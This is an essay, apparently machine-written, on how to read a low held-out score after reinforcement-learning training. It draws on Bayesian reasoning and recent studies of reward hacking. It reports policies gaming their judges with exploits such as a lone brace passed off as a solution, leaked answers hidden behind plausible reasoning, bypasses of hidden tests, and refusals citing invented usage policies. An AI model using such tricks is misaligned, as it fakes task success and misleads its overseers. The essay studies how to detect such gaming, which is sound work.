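# Whether a weak trained model is evidence against reward hacking

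## What is being inferred, and from what?

Reward hacking occurs when a model in training raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task better. Researchers who look for it in language models often compare the training scores with those from a second scorer that played no part in the training. Sometimes the trained model does badly under the second scorer. Whether this shows that the model never learned to exploit its reward depends mostly on what happened to the training score, whether a trick that fools one scorer would also fool the other, and whether the training could have produced a trick at all.

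### Training against a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, learns from scores on its own answers. It receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem or a medical question, and writes several answers. The training judge, which may be a simple program or another language model, gives each answer a training score, which serves as the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle usually repeats for hundreds of steps.

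A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), weights each answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets a weight of about +2.5 and each rejected one about −0.35, so a single lucky answer can change the policy a lot. If the judge accepts all eight, or none, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

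This arithmetic doesn't depend on why the judge accepted an answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that compare a policy's answer with a reference answer, and found that some accept a lone opening brace, "{", as the solution to a math problem. One judge accepted it on 63% of 471 problems. With that judge, a policy that happens to write only a brace usually gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

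Every judge has flaws because it stands in for something harder to measure. Reward models, for example, are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tied the failures of these models to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Written criteria have the same weakness. In rubric-based training, a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observe that many criteria are templates, such as "well-organized", that recur from prompt to prompt. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that credit wherever the criterion appears, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

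Even an exact check of the final answer doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the flaw can be in the prompt. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a policy on math problems that included the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The policy learned to use the leaked answer while writing plausible reasoning.

The training score cannot expose such errors, because the training judge makes them. So researchers also grade the same answers with a held-out judge, whose score (the held-out score) is never used as a reward. To avoid the expense of collecting human preferences, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the held-out judge in place of human raters, and trained smaller models on its labels to serve as training judges. Yang and colleagues used two judges because the stronger one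 cost twenty times as much as the training judge, so they could afford to run it only every 20 steps.

A held-out judge can also be wrong. Ground truth is correctness established without any judge's opinion, for example by comparison with a reference answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) chose mathematics for the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* because it offers ground truth. They trained the policy on the verdicts of a weaker language model and kept the reference answers for evaluation. Most tasks for which developers would want an AI judge have no reference answers.

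### The inference

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from a weak trained model runs like this:

1. A policy that had learned to exploit judges would score well with the held-out judge.
2. This policy scores badly with the held-out judge.
3. Therefore this policy did not learn to exploit judges.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Premise 2 is a measurement and can be wrong, but Premise 1 is more doubtful. The policy trained against only one judge, and the premise assumes that whatever worked on that judge will work on other judges.

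That assumption holds for a transferable exploit, which fools both judges, but fails for a judge-specific exploit, which fools only the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds, in policies trained against judges that reason before scoring and judges that score at once. Policies trained against the reasoning judges learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbids it, and praise their own refusal. The held-out judge gave these answers high marks. Policies trained against the judges that score at once reached almost the top training score, while the held-out judge marked them down. Someone applying the argument above would wrongly conclude that this second group had not reward hacked.

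The conclusion can also be true but of little use. A policy may learn neither the task nor an exploit because, for example, the learning rate was wrong or the problems were too hard. The absence of hacking in such a run is no reason to trust the judge. Two comparison runs help identify such failures. A gold-reward control repeats the same training recipe with ground truth as the reward, which shows whether the recipe can teach the task. When Kenton and colleagues ran one, accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 77.3% with an automatic answer check as the reward, against 72.6% with the AI judge alone. A positive control uses a known and deliberately easy loophole to show that the setup can produce hacking and detect it. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepts every answer that lacks the usual boxed result, and their policy was exploiting it from step 150.

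### What "weak" can mean

A low score can still be an improvement. In one run by Yang and colleagues, the held-out score on a set of difficult medical questions rose during training to a peak of 31.2%. A score that low may reflect a hard test or a strict judge as much as the policy itself.

Training can also leave a policy about as good as it was before. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to set the level of lockdown in a pandemic simulator, using a flawed reward and a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. Its true reward was −12.26 at the start and −12.20 at the end. A run in which training changed nothing would look like this, but so could one that made the policy better in some respects and worse in others.

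A model that gets worse during training is a different case from one that fails to improve. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model against a small reward model, without the penalty, and treated a larger reward model's score as the true reward. That score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. A drop that large means training changed the policy for the worse, as measured by the larger model, but it is still unclear whether the policy learned to exploit the small reward model or was merely damaged.

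Inferring from a model's weakness that it did not reward hack is least reliable when its held-out score falls below where it started. A flat score is at least consistent with the model having learned little, but a drop needs a cause.

### What "no reward hacking" can mean

The conclusion also needs to be stated carefully, because "no reward hacking" may mean that the policy never tried an exploit, that it tried but never succeeded, or that it occasionally used exploits but never came to do so regularly.

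Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, distinguish attempted exploits from successful ones. They gave finished coding agents 20 long software tasks and, with the help of a language model, rated each of 1,300 attempts for suspicious behaviour. A moderate rating meant that the agent had taken at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the hidden tests. A high rating meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. Agents took steps towards an exploit in 13.8% of the attempts. An exploit counted as successful only if the submitted work contained a bypass and earned a passing grade, so an agent that probed the hidden tests and then failed the task had attempted an exploit without succeeding.

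Lyu and colleagues distinguish stray exploits from exploits that training has reinforced. In one run, they trained a policy with no special preparation against a judge known to be easy to fool. Only 5 of its 76,800 training answers matched any of the 14 known tricks they were tracking, and they counted the run as free of exploitation. Most experiments are meant to test whether training has reinforced a trick, and five scattered answers are no sign of that.

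A low held-out score is most directly evidence about whether the policy succeeded, and only with the held-out judge. It is poor evidence about whether the policy attempted an exploit, since a failed attempt and an honest mistake can get the same low score. The conclusion that the policy did not *learn* to exploit is a claim about habit, so supporting it takes further evidence, usually from checking the training score and reading the answers.

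### Formal definitions and working ones

Two formal definitions of reward hacking have been influential, and neither settles the matter for a weak model. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of a pair of reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the proxy, meaning the reward used in training, and $J_2(\pi)$ for what it can expect under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

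$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 proxy points and 2 true points. The proxy ranks these policies in the opposite order to the true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the two reward functions never rank two policies in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable.

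Skalse and colleagues prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every real judge is therefore hackable in this sense. They call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. Hackability describes what could happen under a reward, so it cannot distinguish one training run from another.

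Laidlaw and colleagues set a threshold that a particular policy can cross. They start from a base policy, typically the model before this round of training, and require the proxy $\tilde{R}$ to correlate positively with the true reward $R$ over the base policy's behaviour. That keeps out rewards that were never sensible to begin with. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy:

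$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which goes along with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it never moved. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

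Under this definition, a weak trained model is closer to evidence for reward hacking than against it. If the held-out score is a fair measure of the true reward, a policy that is weaker than before training meets the central condition for reward hacking. Whether it counts as reward hacking also depends on what "optimised" means. A run that wrecked the policy and raised neither score was aimed at the proxy but hardly optimised for it, and the formula alone does not exclude such a run. The definition does exclude a policy that learns several exploits but still ends with a slightly higher true reward than it started with.

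Experimenters mostly use working definitions they can compute from a run. For Lyu and colleagues, exploitation begins when wrong answers of one known type, accepted by the judge, are at least 5 percentage points above their starting share at two checks in a row. Kenton and colleagues look for a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the answers. Yang and colleagues look for training and held-out scores to diverge, reasoning that a judge with a constant bias would shift its score curve without changing the curve's shape. Wang and colleagues test each answer by replacing the leaked hint with a wrong one. An answer counts as a hack if it was right with the true hint but fails with the false one.

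These tests can disagree about the same weak model. If a policy's training score doubles while its held-out score stays the same, it has not hacked its reward by the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues, because it is no worse than the base policy. The test of Yang and colleagues would register a divergence. Lyu and colleagues would find an event only if the newly accepted wrong answers shared one of the patterns they track, so they could miss a policy that used a new trick or a dozen small ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into a single rate, and asks researchers to state the rule by which they judged something an exploit. Stating that rule is at least as important when researchers report no hacking.

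### The same score, read the other way

Much published work treats a low held-out score as a sign that hacking took place. Liu and colleagues call their policies with high training scores and falling held-out scores cases of "severe reward hacking". Kenton and colleagues call rising reward combined with falling accuracy "a hallmark of reward hacking". Yang and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues before them, take a held-out score that falls during training as evidence that the policy is exploiting the training judge. Treating a weak model as evidence against hacking means drawing the opposite conclusion from the same kind of score. However, all four studies compare the held-out score with a training score that was still rising, and the inference as stated does not mention the training score.

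## How much should a low held-out score change one's mind?

The argument from a weak model is valid only because its first premise allows no exceptions. Judge-specific exploits are exceptions, so a more careful researcher would claim only that a policy that had learned to exploit judges would *probably* score well with the held-out judge. From that weaker premise, a low score doesn't imply that the policy hasn't learned to exploit judges, or even that it probably hasn't.

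### Why "probably" breaks the argument

Logicians call the strict form, "if A then B; not B; so not A", modus tollens. The softened form, "if A then probably B; not B; so probably not A", is invalid, as the philosopher Elliott Sober shows in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*. Cohen's *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, a critique of significance testing in psychology, gives a short counterexample. An American is probably not a member of Congress, because so few Americans are. By the softened form, it would follow that a member of Congress is probably not an American.

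How much an observation should change one's mind about a hypothesis depends on how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, compared with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Few Americans sit in Congress, but only Americans do, so learning that someone sits in Congress shows that they are American, even though most Americans don't.

Sober argues that an observation that is improbable under a hypothesis need not count against it even slightly, and can be strong evidence for it. He uses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone owns two urns and sends a servant to fetch one of them. In the first urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the second 0.0001% are. The owner draws a ball from the urn the servant brings, and it is white. That was unlikely if the servant brought the first urn, but it was 20,000 times less likely if the servant brought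 the second, so the white ball is strong evidence that the servant brought the first.

Evidence therefore has to be weighed between hypotheses. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that the policy learned to hack its reward and $L$ for a low held-out score. Bayes' theorem then gives

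$$\frac{P(H \mid L)}{P(\text{not } H \mid L)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(L \mid H)}{P(L \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The odds of hacking after seeing the score equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1, or a 75% probability, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however low the score was.

In a note, Sober shows how to repair the softened argument by adding the premise that the hypothesis was initially no more probable than the observation. The hypothesis's probability after the observation then cannot exceed $P(L \mid H)$, so if that is small, the hypothesis is improbable. The Congress example breaks this condition because a randomly chosen person is far more likely to be an American than a member of Congress. For a weak model, the condition helps with one kind of exploit but not with hacking in general.

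### When a null result counts

Medical statisticians have long faced a version of this problem. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it fails to find a significant difference between treatments. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had 100, which gave it a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference if one existed. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

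That conclusion was unwarranted because a null result is evidence against a difference only to the extent that the test would have detected one. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial of two identical treatments finds no significant difference 95% of the time. This trial would also have found none 95% of the time if the treatments did differ, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result was no evidence either way. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the difference would have missed it only 10% of the time, so the same null result would have favoured "no difference" by 9.5 to 1.

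Ignoring this can cause harm. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but the 24 trials pooled showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value because most of the individual trials had looked like failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same ratio to safety tests in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model and get none. With 520 prompts, a clean result favours a harmful-output rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. To weigh a clean result, testers need to know how often their procedure succeeds on a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report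 this success rate.

Someone who infers from a weak model that it did not hack is treating the low held-out score as a null result, where a detection would have been a policy that fooled the held-out judge. The low score counts against hacking only if policies that hack usually fool that judge, and do so more often than honest policies earn a good score from it. The second condition is easy to forget, but it matters because successful honest runs also produce good held-out scores.

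*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, explains that one's current probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a low held-out score makes hacking less likely, a high one must make it more likely, which few researchers would accept. Most would find a high score reassuring, so to be consistent they must find a low one at least slightly worrying. The essay's example of this inconsistency is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which both a wicked life and a virtuous life counted as proof of guilt.

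### Four explanations

"Hacked" and "did not hack" are each too broad for a direct estimate of the probability of a low score, so it helps to split each in two. A policy that hacked learned either a transferable exploit or a judge-specific one. A policy that did not hack either got better at the task (real improvement) or learned neither the task nor an exploit (failed training).

More than one of these explanations can apply to a real run, for instance when a policy improves for a while and then starts to exploit the judge. For the arithmetic, each run counts under the explanation that accounts for most of the change in the policy.

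Sober faces the same difficulty with the hypothesis that an intelligent designer made the eye. Different designers would have made different eyes, so the probability of the eye we observe, given that some designer made it, is an average over possible designers, weighted by how probable each one is. He thinks nobody can approximate that average. For reward hacking the average has only two terms, but it still depends on how likely each kind of exploit was beforehand.

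### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. "Low" means the held-out score ended no higher than it began, and "flat" means the same for the training score.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of a low held-out score | Chance of a flat training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable exploit | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Judge-specific exploit | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
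| Real improvement | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Failed training | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first two rows are both hacking, and together they start at 50%. A judge-specific exploit gets a low held-out score only 80% of the time because the policy may also have improved a little. Real improvement sometimes gets a low held-out score too, because the held-out test is very hard or the held-out judge is strict. Exploits raise the training score almost by definition, and the 0.05 allows for noise and for tricks too rare to move the average. The example also assumes that the two scores are independent given the explanation.

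Suppose first that a researcher knows only that the held-out score was low. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a low score gives 0.02, 0.24, 0.045 and 0.18, which add up to 0.485. The two kinds of exploit account for 0.26 of that, so the probability of hacking rises slightly, from 50% to 0.26 / 0.485, or 54%.

A low held-out score should change one's mind only slightly, because policies that hack and policies that don't score low about equally often. A hacking policy scores low 52% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of exploit, and a policy that did not hack scores low 45% of the time, averaged over real improvement and failed training. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.16. A high score would have lowered the probability of hacking from 50% to 47%, a similarly small change.

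Although the overall probability of an exploit barely changes, a low score lowers the probability of a transferable exploit from 20% to 4% and raises that of a judge-specific one from 30% to 49%. Sober's extra premise holds for the transferable exploit because its initial probability of 20% is below the 48.5% chance of a low score, so its probability after a low score cannot exceed 10%. A researcher with a weak model can reasonably conclude that it probably did not learn to fool judges in general, but that conclusion does not extend to the judge that trained it.

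### Adding the training score

Sober also invokes the principle of total evidence, which requires evaluating a theory on all the available evidence. Here that includes the training score, which every run produces.

If the training score rose, failed training becomes unlikely, and the probability of hacking rises from 50% to 62% before anyone looks at the held-out score. A low held-out score then raises it to 81%. If the training score stayed flat, the probability of hacking falls from 50% to 11%, and a low held-out score lowers it to 7%. In that second case, it is right to infer that a weak model probably didn't hack, but most of the drop comes from the flat training score.

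| Explanation | Beforehand | Held-out low, training score unknown | Held-out low, training score rose | Held-out low, training score flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable exploit | 20% | 4% | 6% | under 1% |
| Judge-specific exploit | 30% | 49% | 75% | 7% |
| Real improvement | 30% | 9% | 13% | 3% |
| Failed training | 20% | 37% | 6% | 90% |
| Hacking (both exploits) | 50% | 54% | 81% | 7% |

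Percentages may not add up exactly because of rounding.

A low held-out score favours hacking by about 2.6 to 1 when the training score rose, but counts against it by about 1.5 to 1 when the training score stayed flat. Hacking policies get a low held-out score 52% of the time in both cases, and only the rate for runs without hacking changes. When the training score rose, nearly all of those runs are real improvements, and only about 20% of them get a low held-out score. When it stayed flat, most of them are failed runs, and about 79% get a low score.

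So a researcher who reports only that the held-out score was low has left out the fact that determines which way it points.

### What the answer is sensitive to

The most important assumption is how the probability of hacking divides between the two kinds of exploit. If the overall probability stays at 50% but transferable and judge-specific exploits are equally likely, at 25% each, a low held-out score on its own leaves the probability of hacking unchanged. If transferable exploits have a probability of 40% and judge-specific ones 10%, the low score reduces the probability of hacking to 35%. Someone who believes that most exploits would fool any judge is therefore right, given that belief, to treat a weak model as some evidence against hacking, provided they know nothing about the training score.

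Once the training score has risen, that belief has to be much stronger for a low held-out score to count against hacking. Transferable exploits would have to make up more than about 85% of all the hacking one expected. With the 40% and 10% split, a low held-out score still raises the probability of hacking slightly, from 62% to 66%. Experiments are needed to measure how often exploits carry over from one judge to another, which probably depends on how alike the two judges are.

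The independence assumption matters less, and relaxing it mostly strengthens the case for hacking when the scores diverge. Two competent judges tend to agree about answers that really are better, so a policy that improved enough to raise its training score should seldom get a low held-out score. If the chance of such a policy getting a low held-out score were 5% instead of 15%, the probability of hacking, given a rising training score and a low held-out score, would be 89% instead of 81%.

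Starting probabilities can matter a great deal. Cohen gives the example of a screening test for schizophrenia that detects 95% of cases and correctly clears 97% of healthy people. Only 2% of adults have the condition, so about 60% of those who test positive are healthy. Similarly, if the starting probability of hacking is 5% instead of 50%, with the other probabilities kept in proportion, a rising training score with a low held-out score raises it to only 18%.

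50% is therefore a poor default, and there is some evidence about what to use instead. Lyu and colleagues planted known tricks in their policies before training and saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, but in none of the runs on easy ones. They could also estimate the risk beforehand from how often the policy produced a trick and how often the judge accepted it. Such an estimate is a much better starting point than a general suspicion of AI judges.

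### Reading the two scores together

The leading explanation for each combination of scores, with its probability in the original example, is as follows.

| | Training score rose | Training score stayed flat |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score low | Judge-specific exploit (75%) | Failed training (90%) |
| Held-out score not low | Real improvement (50%), with transferable exploit second (37%) | Real improvement (46%), with failed training second (32%) |

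The top left cell holds the pattern that most published work treats as hacking. Liu and colleagues saw it in policies trained against judges that score immediately. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern using ground truth in place of a held-out judge. The training judge accepted more and more answers to school math problems while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Failed training is an unlikely explanation in this cell, but still worth checking for. In Wang's gold-reward control, the larger of two policies gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy, while the smaller one made no detectable gain, so the smaller policy's lack of progress under the AI judge can't be attributed to the judge alone.

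The claim "it did not learn to hack" is most likely to be true in the top right cell. It is also least informative there, because a run that taught the policy nothing would usually land in that cell whether or not the judge was easy to exploit.

The held-out judge is little help in the bottom left cell, because real improvement and a transferable exploit each raise both scores. The refusals with invented policies that Liu and colleagues found would fall in this cell. Telling real improvement from an exploit requires ground truth or a careful reading of the answers.

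The bottom right cell should be rare, at about 6% of runs in the example. It could contain policies that improved in a way the training judge missed, or failed runs that scored well on the held-out test by chance.

A single run can also move from one cell to another. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, both scores rose until about step 240, which puts the run in the bottom left cell. The training judge's score then kept rising, to 72%, while the held-out score declined, and the held-out judge rated the policy worse at step 600 than at step 240. Measured from step 240, the run belongs in the top left cell. Anyone placing a run in the table has to say which two checkpoints they are comparing, because comparing one from before the peak with one from after it can hide the decline.

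## What does a low held-out score mean when the training score has risen?

When the training score has risen and the held-out score has not, the model has most likely learned an exploit specific to the training judge. Failed training would seldom raise the training score, and real improvement would usually raise both scores.

Memorisation can produce the same pattern without fooling any judge, because a policy that trains on the same problems many times may memorise their answers, which raises its score on those problems but not on new ones. Kenton and colleagues saw a much wider gap between reward on training problems and on unseen problems when the reward came from an exact answer check than when it came from an AI judge. Researchers can rule out memorisation by having both judges grade the same answers to problems the policy never trained on, so that any gap between the scores comes from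 the judges.

### Two policies with the same score

The standard account of this pattern comes from the experiments that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They wanted to know how the held-out score, which they treated as the true reward, changes as a policy moves away from where it started. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one samples answers from the trained policy, works out how much more probable each answer is under the trained policy than under the initial one, and averages the logarithm of that ratio:

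$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if training changed nothing, and it grew steadily throughout their runs. Writing $d$ for its square root, and setting the initial policy's true reward to zero, they found that reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

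Here $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs how quickly they shrink. The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Beyond that distance, further training makes the policy worse even as its score from the training judge keeps rising. Larger training judges had a smaller $\beta$, so policies trained against them could move further before peaking, and their peaks were higher.

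For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = e^3$, or about 20. For simplicity, the table uses $d$ as the training score.

| Distance $d$ | True reward | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 50 |
| 60 | −1.4 | 60 |

The held-out judge gives nearly the same score to a policy at $d = 1$, which has barely trained, and a policy at $d = 50$, which has gone far past the peak and lost almost four-fifths of what it had gained. Someone who sees only that score can't tell them apart, but the training score clearly distinguishes them.

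Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted their training scores well, although the scores eventually grew roughly linearly with $d$. Their formula for the true reward probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Neither problem matters much here, because any curve that climbs from zero, peaks and comes back down passes through the low values twice.

The KL divergence is no substitute for the training score. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without raising either score. A large divergence with a low held-out score could therefore mean that training damaged the policy or that the policy over-optimised its reward. Many training recipes penalise divergence to keep the policy close to its starting point, but in Gao and colleagues' runs this did not make the judge any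 harder to exploit. The penalty affected the held-out score much as stopping early did.

### A slower rise is weaker evidence than a fall

The held-out score may have risen too, but more slowly than the training score. Suppose the training judge's score equals the true reward plus random noise. Selecting high-scoring answers then selects partly for true reward and partly for noise that happened to raise the score. If true reward and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of training score brings only half a point of true reward on average, so the policy is still improving, but by less than the training score suggests.

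Gao and colleagues show that with noise of this kind the true reward always rises along with the training score, so the declines they observed must have had another cause. They attribute the declines mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

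Optimizing against a flawed judge doesn't always make the held-out score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing answers by its scores does no harm. The paper also describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which selecting among a finished model's answers could make the true reward improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. So the lack of an early peak in the held-out score doesn't rule out hacking. If the decline starts at once, the held-out score is low at every checkpoint, and a researcher who ignores the training score could easily mistake the run for failed training.

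### What determines the peak

Recent theoretical work examines how far a model can be optimised against a judge before the true reward starts to fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward does worse than one that ignores the reward, unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying it. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a crude reward can improve its performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

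Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data behind the judge, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. If the judge learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

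While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, more optimisation helps. Once $K$ is larger, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimisation risks exploiting the judge's mistakes. In their experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and they increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000. This multiplied the data by 500 but only about doubled $\log M$, so the formula predicts a gain 1.4 times as large. For the smallest training judge, a curve of this form accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for growth in proportion to $M$.

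Aouad and colleagues tested ways of selecting and reweighting sampled answers and left training a policy to future work, so the exact formula may not hold for reinforcement learning. If the general point does hold, the same amount of optimisation can leave one policy short of its peak and push another past it. In that case, a low held-out score after a short run could mean that the policy was overoptimised rather than undertrained, particularly if its judge was trained on little data.

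### Counting undeserved credit

In rubric-based training, the judge rules on each criterion separately. This allows a finer comparison than a pair of training and held-out score curves, which cannot show which rewards were undeserved. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. For each subject, they ran the same recipe twice, changing only the training judge.

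Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a panel of held-out judges. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. Because the panel graded the same answers against the same rubrics, any gap between the training and held-out scores had to come from how the judges applied the criteria.

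Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit, and asked what share of that credit the panel rejected. Let $C_t$ be the total weight of the criteria for which the training judge gives credit at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one. Let $U_t$ be the weight of those among them that, according to all three panel members, the answer fails. Then

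$$\text{exploitation rate at checkpoint } t = \frac{U_t}{C_t}.$$

If the policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. The measure is cautious because a criterion doesn't count toward the rate if even one panel member accepts the answer.

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. The exploitation rate climbed from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, the two scores moved together, and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

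The high starting rates mostly reflect a judge that makes many mistakes, so the relevant evidence is the increase. Because the training score also rose sharply, the policy must have been accumulating credit that it did not deserve. Random judging errors could produce an increase on their own if the policy stopped improving, since they would make up a growing share of new credit as genuine new credit declined. But the judge would credit a criterion at one checkpoint and withdraw the credit at the next, which would leave the training score flat.

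Most of the undeserved credit came from ordinary grading mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of them, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit to an answer that included only some of them. In another 21%, the answer only touched on the right topic. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have learned to write more of the answers that its judge already misgraded.

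The decline also appeared on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost only a quarter of its earlier gain, so it still finished well above its starting point, but the policy trained by the same method with the strong judge kept improving to about 0.32.

### A check without a held-out judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that depends only on the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint they put the rubric into the prompt and had the policy write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then computed the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that the policy assigned to those answers, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it:

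$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}.$$

This gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer an ordinary prompt the way it would if it could see the rubric.

The gap kept closing until the end of training with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stopped closing partway through and then levelled off or widened. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.91. The training judge's score was highest at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so someone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

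The check works only if the answers written with the rubric did not get worse. In the runs with the weak judge, where that risk was greatest, the panel's scores for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 on medical questions. The untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, higher than any trained policy scored without it. The model could already satisfy most of the criteria, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why its held-out score stalled.

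Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of subject and judge only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs. They repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel can also be wrong, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as such experts agree with each other. Its verdicts depend on the rubric being sound, and judges who graded without a rubric preferred the untrained model even to the policies trained with the strong judge.

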